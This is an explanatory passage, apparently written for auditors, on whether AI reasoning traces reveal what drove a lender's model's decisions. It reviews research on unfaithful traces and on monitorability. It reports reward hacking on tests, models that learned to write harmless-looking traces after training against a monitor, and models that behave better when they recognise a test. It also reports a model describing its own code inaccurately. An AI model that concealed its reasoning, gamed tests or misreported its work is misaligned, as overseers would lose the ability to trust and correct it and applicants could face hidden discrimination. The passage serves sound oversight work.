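A reasoning trace can omit what influenced the answer even when the model needs the trace to reach that answer. Emmons and colleagues had argued that a trace becomes informative once the task is too hard to solve without one. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a difficult medical diagnosis task, using cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace and so could not have settled on it beforehand. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but almost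 none of the traces included either as a reason.

The figures of 19% and 24% are minimums. For the lender, the corresponding calculation is:

minimum share influenced = (refusal rate with "Ghana" − refusal rate with "Austria") / refusal rate with "Ghana"

With the invented results for file 17, this is (84 − 42) / 84 = 50%. At least half of the refusals of the original application depended on nationality, provided that "Ghana" did not also prevent refusals that would have happened with "Austria". If only 5% of the refusal traces gave nationality as a reason, the traces would have omitted a real influence in at least 45% of the refusals. The auditor could not tell which ones, because any single refusal might have happened anyway. This test can therefore show that the model's traces omit nationality in general, but not that the trace in the folder did.

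### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from the earlier evidence that chain of thought, the research term for a reasoning trace, does not amount to an explanation of the model. Out of 1,000 recent papers that used it, they estimate that 244 treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes.
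2. Traces often fail these conditions. Besides leaving out hints, models make mistakes in a trace and then continue as if they had written the correct figure. They also take shortcuts that they don't report. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but when asked how, it described carrying the one.
3. The failures probably have a structural cause. A transformer works along many routes at once, and a sequence of sentences can describe at most one of them. A model may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace.
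4. Training has fixed this only in part. Reasoning models still omit many hints, and models trained against a monitor that reads their traces have learned to write harmless ones while misbehaving.

They conclude that nobody should treat a trace as sufficient evidence of how a model works without further checks, especially in fields such as medicine and law. They still consider traces useful for communication and debugging, and don't want to abolish them.

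The most direct reply is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They accept that the computation runs along many routes, but argue that a missing hint doesn't by itself show that a trace is unfaithful. Any account short enough to read has to leave something out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete and still describe part of the real process. Barez and colleagues don't demand a sentence for every internal operation either. The two sides disagree about whether a faithful trace has to mention a cue that changed the answer.

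Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual experiment with three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces left out the hint. When they replaced these traces with three dots, one model changed its answer in up to 60% of cases, which means that the trace had been contributing to the answer. The share was much lower for other models and hints. When the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, a larger Llama model hardly ever changed its answer.

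They also sampled many traces for the same question. If c out of n traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces does so is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. If 5 out of 50 traces for file 17 mentioned nationality, one randomly chosen trace would have a 10% chance of mentioning it, and a sample of ten would have a 69% chance of including at least one that did. With the professor hint, the figure for one small model came close to 90% at 16 traces. With the metadata hint, it hardly rose for any of the three small models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign that many single traces were merely incomplete. But the figure rises with k whenever even one trace mentions the hint, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the traces that omit the hint were merely incomplete. It gives an auditor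 another reason to request every trace of a file.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping traces. For the lender's model, the auditor would take the trace that the model wrote for the Austrian version of an application and insert it after the Ghanaian version, and the other way round:

direct effect = p(Ghana form, Austria trace) − p(Austria form, Austria trace)

indirect effect = p(Austria form, Ghana trace) − p(Austria form, Austria trace)

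Each p is the probability of refusal. Suppose it is 42% when both the form and the trace are Austrian, 52% when only the form is changed to Ghanaian, and 70% when only the trace is changed. The direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 28, so nationality would affect the decision mainly through the trace. The Ghanaian trace might describe two missed payments as a serious pattern while the Austrian trace describes the same two as a minor lapse, and neither might mention citizenship. Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects in many of their tests, with traces that never mentioned the hint.

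They count this in favor of the trace, since it was part of how the decision was made and not an excuse added later. This is a problem for the lender, whose traces could be faithful in this sense and still conceal discrimination. The claim that nationality had no influence depends on the traces being complete, which Zaman and Srivastava say can't be expected. They also write that they "do not claim all CoTs are faithful". They and Barez and colleagues agree on the narrower point that a factor may have influenced a decision even if the trace doesn't mention it.

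### How the rate depends on the judge

When there are thousands of traces, software usually decides whether each one acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces from the earlier experiment. A search for key phrases gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to check the traces without such phrases raised the rate to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a hint as acknowledged only if the trace treated it as a reason for the answer rather than mentioning it in passing, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

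The overall figures hide larger disagreements about particular hints:

| Hint | Key phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer that the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, 883 traces passed under the phrase search and panel but failed under Claude Sonnet 4, and only two did the reverse. Many traces mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The models' rankings also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under one method and seventh under the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any classifier is correct, and recommends publishing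 a range.

Other studies have the same difficulty. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether a model that gave a correct final answer had silently ignored the planted mistake or openly corrected it. The share labeled as silently ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Their main result held because it relied on whether the final answer was wrong, which all versions of the judge treated the same way. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did mention it, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be poor at finding mentions if mentions are rare. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

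These judges knew which hint to look for, and reading the text is a weak test without that knowledge. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether traces from a Qwen3 model were faithful. The judge's balanced accuracy averaged about 58% over five datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Their method, which uses the model's internal states, reached about 75%, but it needs access to the parameters and labeled training examples. An auditor who reads the lender's traces closely for signs of insincerity should not expect to do much better than chance.

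The lender could exploit this ambiguity. "The applicant is a citizen of Ghana" only repeats the form, while "a foreign citizen might leave the country before repaying" uses citizenship as a reason. A phrase search would count both as acknowledgments, which would overstate how often the lender's traces acknowledge citizenship's influence. If the lender reports an acknowledgment rate, the auditor should ask for the judge's exact instructions, run a second judge with stricter ones, and label a random sample by hand.

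### Fifty traces without nationality

The lender's 50 traces would look the way they do if nationality had no influence on its model. They could also look that way if nationality changed many of the recommendations, because models often omit such influences from their traces, and the lender chose the files and may have chosen among several traces for each. The traces therefore do little to show which explanation is correct.

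A trace that gives nationality as a reason is more informative, because a model that ignores the nationality line is unlikely to write that a foreign citizen might leave before repaying. It still does not prove that nationality affected the answer, since a model can mention something that made no difference. The auditor should rerun that file with another nationality and then look for similar files. A trace may also mention nationality only to dismiss it. In the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This shows that the model registered the information, but the auditor still has to test the claim that it was irrelevant.

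To find out what silence is worth for this particular model, the auditor can run the planted-cue experiment with the lender's own form, where the nationality line serves as the cue:

1. Draw applications from foreign citizens at random.
2. Run each of them many times as submitted and many times with "Austria" in place of the real nationality, changing every mention of it.
3. Find the files where refusal is clearly more common with the real nationality, and confirm the difference in fresh runs, since some differences will be accidental.
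4. Calculate the minimum share of these refusals that nationality influenced.
5. Sort the refusal traces into those that give nationality as a reason, those that repeat or dismiss it, and those that leave it out.

Suppose nationality influenced at least 40% of the refusals in the affected files, but only 4% of the traces give it as a reason. The auditor can then write that the model's traces usually omit nationality when it influences a refusal, and that the 50 traces that don't mention it do not support the lender's claim. The reruns would also have directly disproved that claim. If most of the influenced refusals had traces that gave nationality as a reason, its absence from traces in other files would be some evidence that it had no influence there, and the auditor could calculate the strength of that evidence from the measured rates.

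If changing the nationality never affects the recommendation, the lender's claim has good support, but from the reruns rather than the traces. The auditor would have no changed answers from which to calculate an acknowledgment rate. The auditor could plant another influence, such as a note that the branch manager favors refusal, and check whether it appears in the traces. This would give a rough idea of how often the model's traces disclose influences, but not a rate for nationality, because in Young's experiment the rate for the same models more than doubled from one type of hint to another.

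Published rates can't replace this test, particularly if the lender uses a recent model. The newest models in Gema and colleagues' August 2026 study include DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. All 15 models in the study are open-weight, so it has no figures for current proprietary models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A lender that buys one of these would have to measure the rate itself, and if the supplier provides only summaries of the traces, the measured rate would apply only to the summaries.

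## Judging when a reasoning trace will reveal misbehavior

The lender's traces do little to show that nationality had no influence, because nationality can tip a close decision without any planning. They could be more useful to an auditor looking for misbehavior that does take planning. Suppose the lender also has its model write the software that calculates monthly installments, and the software has to pass 40 tests before staff can use it. The model could cheat by writing code that recognizes the 40 test loans and returns the expected figures without calculating anything. To do this, it has to find the tests, extract the figures and work them into the code, and it will probably write some of that down in its trace.

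*Monitorability* is how accurately a reader of the trace can predict a specified property of the model's behavior. The reader, or *monitor*, is usually another language model. A trace can be monitorable without being faithful, because even a distorted account of how the model wrote the software may contain one sentence that reveals the cheating. An auditor has to measure monitorability separately for each property, since traces that reliably reveal cheating on tests may rarely reveal the influence of nationality.

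### Tasks that require written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps of calculation it can perform before it produces the next token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as *opaque serial depth*, the longest run of consecutive calculations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. The paper gives an upper bound of 21,235 for one version of Gemma 4, a Google model that writes one token at a time.

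The limit depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemma 4, revises a whole block of text many times and passes lists of numbers from one revision to the next. If nobody could read those numbers, its opaque serial depth could be 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce the numbers to a few likely tokens per position without hurting the model's performance, which lowered the figure to 1.1 times. The two models were also about equally monitorable. The researchers warn that future models that reason in hidden numbers may be much harder to read, so an auditor should ask what type of model wrote a trace.

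The best-known practical evidence comes from programming, where Baker and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the tests without doing the task, as in the installment example. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors that could read the traces detected it more effectively than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs. A sentence such as "I can return the expected values for these 40 loans" would lead the lender's auditor to the relevant code. The auditor could then confirm the cheating by running the software on other loans.

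Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that a reasoning trace becomes informative when a model cannot do the task without one, because the trace must then contain some of the reasoning the task requires. When they tested this, models struggled to evade monitors. Bürger and colleagues describe the monitorability in those experiments as perfect or nearly perfect.

### METR's experiment with harder clues

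METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, and not as a story about its own thinking. On this view, planted-cue experiments often give models too little reason to write about the cue. METR changed the experiment in four steps:

1. It assembled 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model could hardly guess, and kept those that the model failed in all ten attempts.
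2. It wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some stated the answer outright, while others required the model to solve a puzzle or count the characters in a line of text.
3. It measured how often the model could work out each clue without writing a trace.
4. It gave the model the problem and the clue together. If the model now answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

The three clues that METR copied from an earlier Anthropic experiment, including a professor's opinion, were so simple that every model understood them without a reasoning trace. For clues that the models needed a trace to understand, METR examined 21,272 traces and found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out, and those three may have been labeling errors.

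The standard was looser than in most planted-cue experiments. A trace passed if it showed every major step, even if the model wrote that the numbers had come to it in a dream. A lender's trace could therefore pass without showing where a consideration came from.

METR then gave the traces to a second model, OpenAI's o3, which did not see the clues and had to decide whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on the simplest clues. One likely reason is that the answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the trace contains no proper solution. A refusal after two missed payments would not look suspicious in this way, because the missed payments look like a sufficient reason.

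Even these error rates could produce many false alarms in a large audit. If 1% of 20,000 runs involved cheating, the detector would flag about 199 of those 200 runs and about 750 of the others. Only about one flag in five would be correct, so the auditor would still have to investigate each flagged run.

The experiment was also artificial. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the cheating and honest runs came from different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, which newer models have since overtaken. METR also says the trace may reveal nothing when a model takes protected characteristics into account while reviewing a résumé. Reviewing a loan application is a very similar task. In its summary, METR accepts that nobody can take everything in a trace at face value, but suggests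 that a trace "might" still contain enough information for monitoring in practice.

### Influence, process and outcome

These experiments asked different things of the monitor, so their results are hard to compare. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, sorted evaluations into three kinds, which the lender's auditor could apply as follows:

| Kind of evaluation | What the monitor has to predict | Example at the lender |
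|---|---|---|
| Influence (or intervention) | Whether a particular input affected the answer | Did the nationality line contribute to the refusal? |
| Process | Which steps led to the answer | Did the model use the interest rate on the form to work out the installment? |
| Outcome | A property of what the model produced | Does the installment software cheat on its tests? |

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six of these evaluations and applies them to 12 models. The monitor reads the trace and some information about the task, but not the final answer. Influence evaluations work like the planted-cue experiments. Researchers first establish that an input changed the model's behavior, then check whether the monitor detected this influence.

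Outcome evaluations combine a monitor's sensitivity and specificity, its rates of catching real cases and clearing innocent ones:

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

A monitor that flags every trace has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is 0. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating but clears only 40% of the honest runs has a g-mean of 0.6. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports only sensitivity for process evaluations, so a high score there doesn't measure false alarms.

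Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or everything. Engels and colleagues report that monitors with access to traces strongly outperformed those without it. An auditor should ask a submitter for the same comparison, because if a monitor detects cheating just as well from the code alone, the traces add nothing to the evidence.

A submitter might quote an average over all three kinds, which could hide a very low influence score. The lender's claim about nationality needs an influence score, and good results on cheating in code cannot replace it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. When the installment software cheats, the code provides a second clue. A refusal that depended on nationality looks like any other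 refusal, so the trace may be the only sign in the applicant's file.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues accept that needing a trace makes a difference, but argue that Emmons and colleagues drew the line too simply. A model may need its trace to reach a decision without needing it to take account of the factor that worries an auditor. They therefore distinguish four levels, shown here with examples from the lender:

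| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the trace at all | The application is so weak that the model could refuse it at once |
| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach its answer | It first has to add up income from several sources, but can then take nationality into account in one step |
| 2 | The model cannot process the factor separately from the trace | Nationality makes many small judgments in the trace slightly harsher |
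| 3.m | Processing the factor takes at least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to it | The model works through residence rules and foreign court procedures to estimate whether the lender could recover the debt abroad |

Each level includes the conditions of the levels before it. A step here means one pass through the model's layers, which produces one token.

To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues used medical cases with 22 pieces of information about each patient and ten possible thyroid conditions. They deleted the sentence containing one piece of information and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without that sentence. The cases that the model could almost never diagnose without a trace meet the condition for Level 1.

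Another model then sorted the traces into those that ignored the information, those that merely repeated it and those that used it in the reasoning. Only the last group counted as admitting the information's influence. This distinction matters because models often copy out all the patient's details at the start. The researchers checked 498 of the labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them, depending on the dataset.

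In these tests, the traces almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex or of a clinical attribute called "query on thyroxine". The main model was Qwen3-8B. In a second dataset with 48 possible illnesses, its traces also often did not mention the influence of sex and age.

The omitted information had most of its influence while the model was writing the trace, not after it had settled on a diagnosis, which puts these failures at Level 2. The researchers took traces written without the patient's sex, stopped each one once the model had settled on a diagnosis, and only then added that information. This produced about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry.

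*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model would leave out something that shaped its text. Each statement in a trace generally has a function, and mentioning an influence may not help the model reach its answer. For example, if a trace already calls two missed payments a serious pattern, the model can reach a refusal without mentioning nationality, even if nationality influenced that judgment.

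Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become monitorable at Level 3 if the factor requires enough consecutive steps. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested tasks of this type, which would explain how both teams could be right. This is still a hypothesis, and a model could in principle write unrelated words while it worked on the factor. An auditor should therefore ask whether the misconduct itself requires a long calculation, rather than how difficult the whole task is.

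The study has several limits. It used harmless medical and sports questions as stand-ins for misconduct, and its models had at most 31 billion parameters because the experiments took about 5,000 hours of processor time. It also assumes that a factor with a clear effect on the answer is important enough for a readable trace to mention. That assumption is open to dispute when the factor only tips a close decision. A lender may have difficulty raising this objection under anti-discrimination law, though, because in a close decision a forbidden factor could determine whether an applicant gets the loan.

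### Calculating the score for the lender

The monitorability score for influence uses the minimum share of influenced answers that the auditor calculated for file 17, here called R:

score = share of traces that admit the influence / R, capped at 1

The share of admissions counts only traces that led to the answer in question, which for the lender means refusals.

File 31 is a borderline application from another foreign citizen. The auditor runs it 1,000 times as submitted and gets 400 refusals. The auditor then changes the applicant's nationality to "Austria" and gets 300 refusals in another 1,000 runs. R is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25, so at least 100 of the 400 refusals depended on nationality. Nationality appears as a reason in only eight of the 400 refusal traces, or 2%. The score is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08.

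The other 392 refusal traces do not give nationality as a reason, but at least 92 of those refusals depended on it. If the auditor picks one of these traces at random, the chance that nationality influenced the refusal is at least 23%, compared with 25% across all 400 refusals. A monitor that detected nationality as accurately as METR's detector recognized clues would miss about one of the 100 affected refusals and clear about 289 of the other 300. The chance that nationality influenced a cleared refusal would then be about 0.3%. An auditor can rely on the absence of a warning only if someone has measured how often the monitor gives one when it should.

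A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. If 100 of the 400 traces had given nationality as a reason, the score would be 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, yet all 100 could belong to refusals that would have happened anyway. Fu and colleagues proved that the score is only an upper limit on the share of refusals caused by nationality that a monitor detects. They added a lower limit:

lower limit = (share of traces that admit the influence + R − 1) / R, or 0 if this is negative

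| Refusal traces that give nationality as a reason | Lower limit | Score (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The two limits can move in opposite directions. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, extra training raised a small model's result by 12.45 points under the upper limit and lowered it by 6.22 points under the lower one. A submitter that reports a good score should therefore report both limits. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in October 2026.

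A trace can also score well and be useless to a reader. A model that named every field on the form as a reason for every refusal would get a perfect score. Guan and colleagues' full measure also counts false alarms, but Bürger and colleagues leave them out because comparing runs with and without a factor usually can't prove that it had no influence on a given answer. The auditor can at least read a sample of the traces and check whether they give nationality a specific role or just include it in a list.

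The calculation needs many runs. With 50 runs of each version of file 31, the margin of error for the difference in refusal rates would be about 19 percentage points, so a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected. With 1,000 runs of each, it would be about four points. Bürger and colleagues calculated scores only for effects above eight points, and used separate runs to select cases and to measure them.

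### Training that changes the trace but not the conduct

A monitorability score can become outdated when a developer trains the model further. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

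| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of words related to cheating in the traces | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest cheating | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that the traces did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the model was cheating more, although a count of suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. The use of such words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the traces, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The experiment was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Baker and colleagues had already found such concealment in models trained against a monitor.

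A lender could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its loan officers mark down every trace that cites nationality, and the lender uses their ratings to train the model further. The share of refusal traces for file 31 that give nationality as a reason falls from 20% to 2%. If the refusal rates are still 40% and 30%, applicants are no better off, but the score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.08. The new traces would look much better in a compliance folder. The auditor should ask whether the lender or its supplier ever rewarded, penalized or filtered the text of traces, and should compare traces from before and after if the lender kept them.

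Even training that rewards only correct answers can affect monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models and scored their traces by multiplying a monitor's sensitivity by its specificity. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but the best later score was 0.04 below that peak. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. In one model, training on science questions made traces about code less monitorable.

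Models that performed better did not reliably write more monitorable traces, and traces for harder questions were consistently less monitorable. The lender should therefore not assume that a more capable model writes more informative traces, or that the supplier's monitorability score still holds after the lender has adapted the model to its own loan files.

Developers can also train models to disclose more. Fu and colleagues tried three methods that encourage a model to describe how an input affected its answer, and all three generally improved the scores. If a supplier uses such training, the auditor should test the model on the lender's own forms, because it could learn to discuss the influences in its training examples and still leave out nationality.

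OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more capable. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect signs of this: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Better basic training and some design changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models can increase control over the trace. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not make models less scrutable.

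OpenAI calls both signs imperfect. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the type of instruction and evaluation. A supplier may also have no figure to offer. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its traces unusually well, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Models that recognize a test

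A test score is useful only if the model behaves similarly with real customers. In 2026, system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, gave reasons to doubt that models do. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading reasoning monitors.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. It warns that such reasoning may not remain legible in the trace. A trace with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognize that it was being tested.

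*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that added one line to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line added, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that an auditor could get a much too favorable picture from applications that are obviously tests.

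The same experiment shows the risk of relying on a model's own account. After reading what Fable 5.2 had written about some of its solutions, peralice at first thought the grading software had wrongly marked them as cheating. A closer look at the code showed that its numbers differed materially from the ones the model had described.

The lender's auditor should take test files from real applications and change as little as possible, because a form from "Test Applicant" with a round income and no bank statement might be recognizable as a test. If each run starts afresh, the model cannot detect that it has already read file 31 hundreds of times. The auditor can also compare refusal rates for test files and similar real ones. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test, whatever the traces contain.

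### Audit questions that suit a trace

Before relying on traces, the auditor should consider whether the model could carry out the suspected misconduct without writing down the steps. The answer differs greatly among questions that the lender's auditor might ask:

| Question | Value of the trace | Evidence to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model cheat on the tests of the installment software? | High, because cheating usually takes several steps | The software's results on other loans |
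| Did it calculate the installment by the right method? | High, because the auditor can follow the steps | A separate calculation from the form |
| Did it plan to get around the loan officers' review? | High for a complicated plan, low for a simple omission | Logs of its actions |
| Did nationality influence the recommendation? | An admission is a serious warning, but silence means little | Reruns with another nationality |
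| Did it behave well only because it recognized a test? | A mention is useful, but silence means little | Comparison with similar real files |
| Did the check against the payroll database run? | Low, because the model may write that it did when it failed | The system log |

An auditor can sometimes make misconduct harder to hide. METR gives the example of questioning two copies of a model separately. One copy may be able to invent a false answer without writing out its reasoning, but two copies would have to arrive at the same false answer. The lender's auditor could ask two separate runs how the installment software handles early repayment and compare both answers with the code.

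For misconduct that does require written steps, the auditor can also measure how well a clean trace indicates that no misconduct occurred. Suppose the lender has a monitor that reads every trace from the model's programming work. The auditor mixes 100 runs in which the model is known to have cheated with honest runs, and finds that the monitor catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 3% of the honest runs. The auditor may then write that the monitor reliably detects this type of cheating in the current model version. That finding would not cover a new model version, a different type of cheating or the influence of nationality on a loan decision.

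## How these exhibits affect reviewers' judgment

An auditor will usually look through the lender's folder before any test results arrive, and may already have formed a view from 50 tidy charts and sensible traces by the time they do. An auditor with thousands of files might also have a language model read them and draft the findings. Experiments on human and language-model reviewers suggest that irrelevant or misleading exhibits can affect their conclusions, often without the reviewers noticing.

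### An AI auditor with evidence from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, gave an AI auditor evidence that belonged to a different case. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. It had to interpret 60 passages from laws and other policy documents, including the AI Act, and cite the evidence for each finding. It reported on every passage under ten conditions, which produced 600 reports. The passage and the instructions stayed the same, and only the additional evidence changed:

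- nothing besides the passage (one condition);
- key sentences that software had picked from the passage (one condition);
- the output of a single interpretability tool, which turns a model's internal activity into labels or word lists (five conditions);
- the output of four such tools together (one condition);
- the key sentences plus the output of the four tools (one condition);
- the output of the four tools for a different passage (one condition, the control).

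The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B. The instructions described the passage as the primary source and told the auditor to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding. They did not reveal that the control evidence came from the wrong case.

Human reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures how much a report overinterpreted its evidence or relied on irrelevant entries.

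| Additional evidence | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence, right case | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Key sentences and internal evidence | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence, wrong case | 9.65 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

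The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, so the number of citations is very weak evidence that they support the findings. It cited readable labels especially often, including 93.2% of the available labels from one tool when they belonged to the case and 95.9% when they did not. A program that checked whether each citation matched an entry in the folder would have found nothing wrong.

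In 39 of the 60 control reports, the findings were largely correct but the auditor had seriously misused its evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. One passage, for example, covered confidentiality and complaint handling. The control report was partly right about confidentiality, which the auditor could read about in the passage, but it cited internal evidence about transparency from another case. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusion was reasonable would have missed the misused evidence.

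The wrong evidence also made the conclusions worse, with control reports scoring lower on correctness than reports based on key sentences in 54 of 60 cases. Combining key sentences with the right internal evidence produced the most useful reports, but the combination had about seven times as many entries as the key sentences alone, and misuse was higher in every case. Yoo therefore treats it as a promising design, not as proof that the key sentences guided the auditor correctly.

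The figure of 39 is approximate, because two reviewers who checked 20 of the cases gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 91% of the time. Both models were also small, and a current frontier model might notice the mismatch more often. The study did not test human auditors, and its task was interpreting policy passages, not auditing AI systems. The AI auditor could compare its evidence with the passage, but the lender's auditor has no text that states what influenced the refusal of file 17, so an irrelevant map could be harder to recognize.

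### People looking for a hidden shortcut

Models sometimes learn a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice when a model relies on such a signal. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess models that identify dog breeds. Some models relied on a planted signal and others did not. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

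Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
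| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Saliency maps raised some doubt about the flawed models, but the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and the warning did not lower it further. Participants clearly rejected a flawed model only when they had both the warning and the concept scores. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it suits an auditor who already suspects a particular factor. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal spurious signals that nobody suspected.

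The maps could also raise false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put a tag on images, the maps often highlighted it even for models that did not rely on it. Their similarity to the map expected from a model that relied on the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Dark shading on "Ghana" would therefore justify testing the lender's model, but would not be enough to conclude that the model relies on that word.

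Doctors have similar difficulties with biased models. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians had to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

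### Bar charts from a biased loan model

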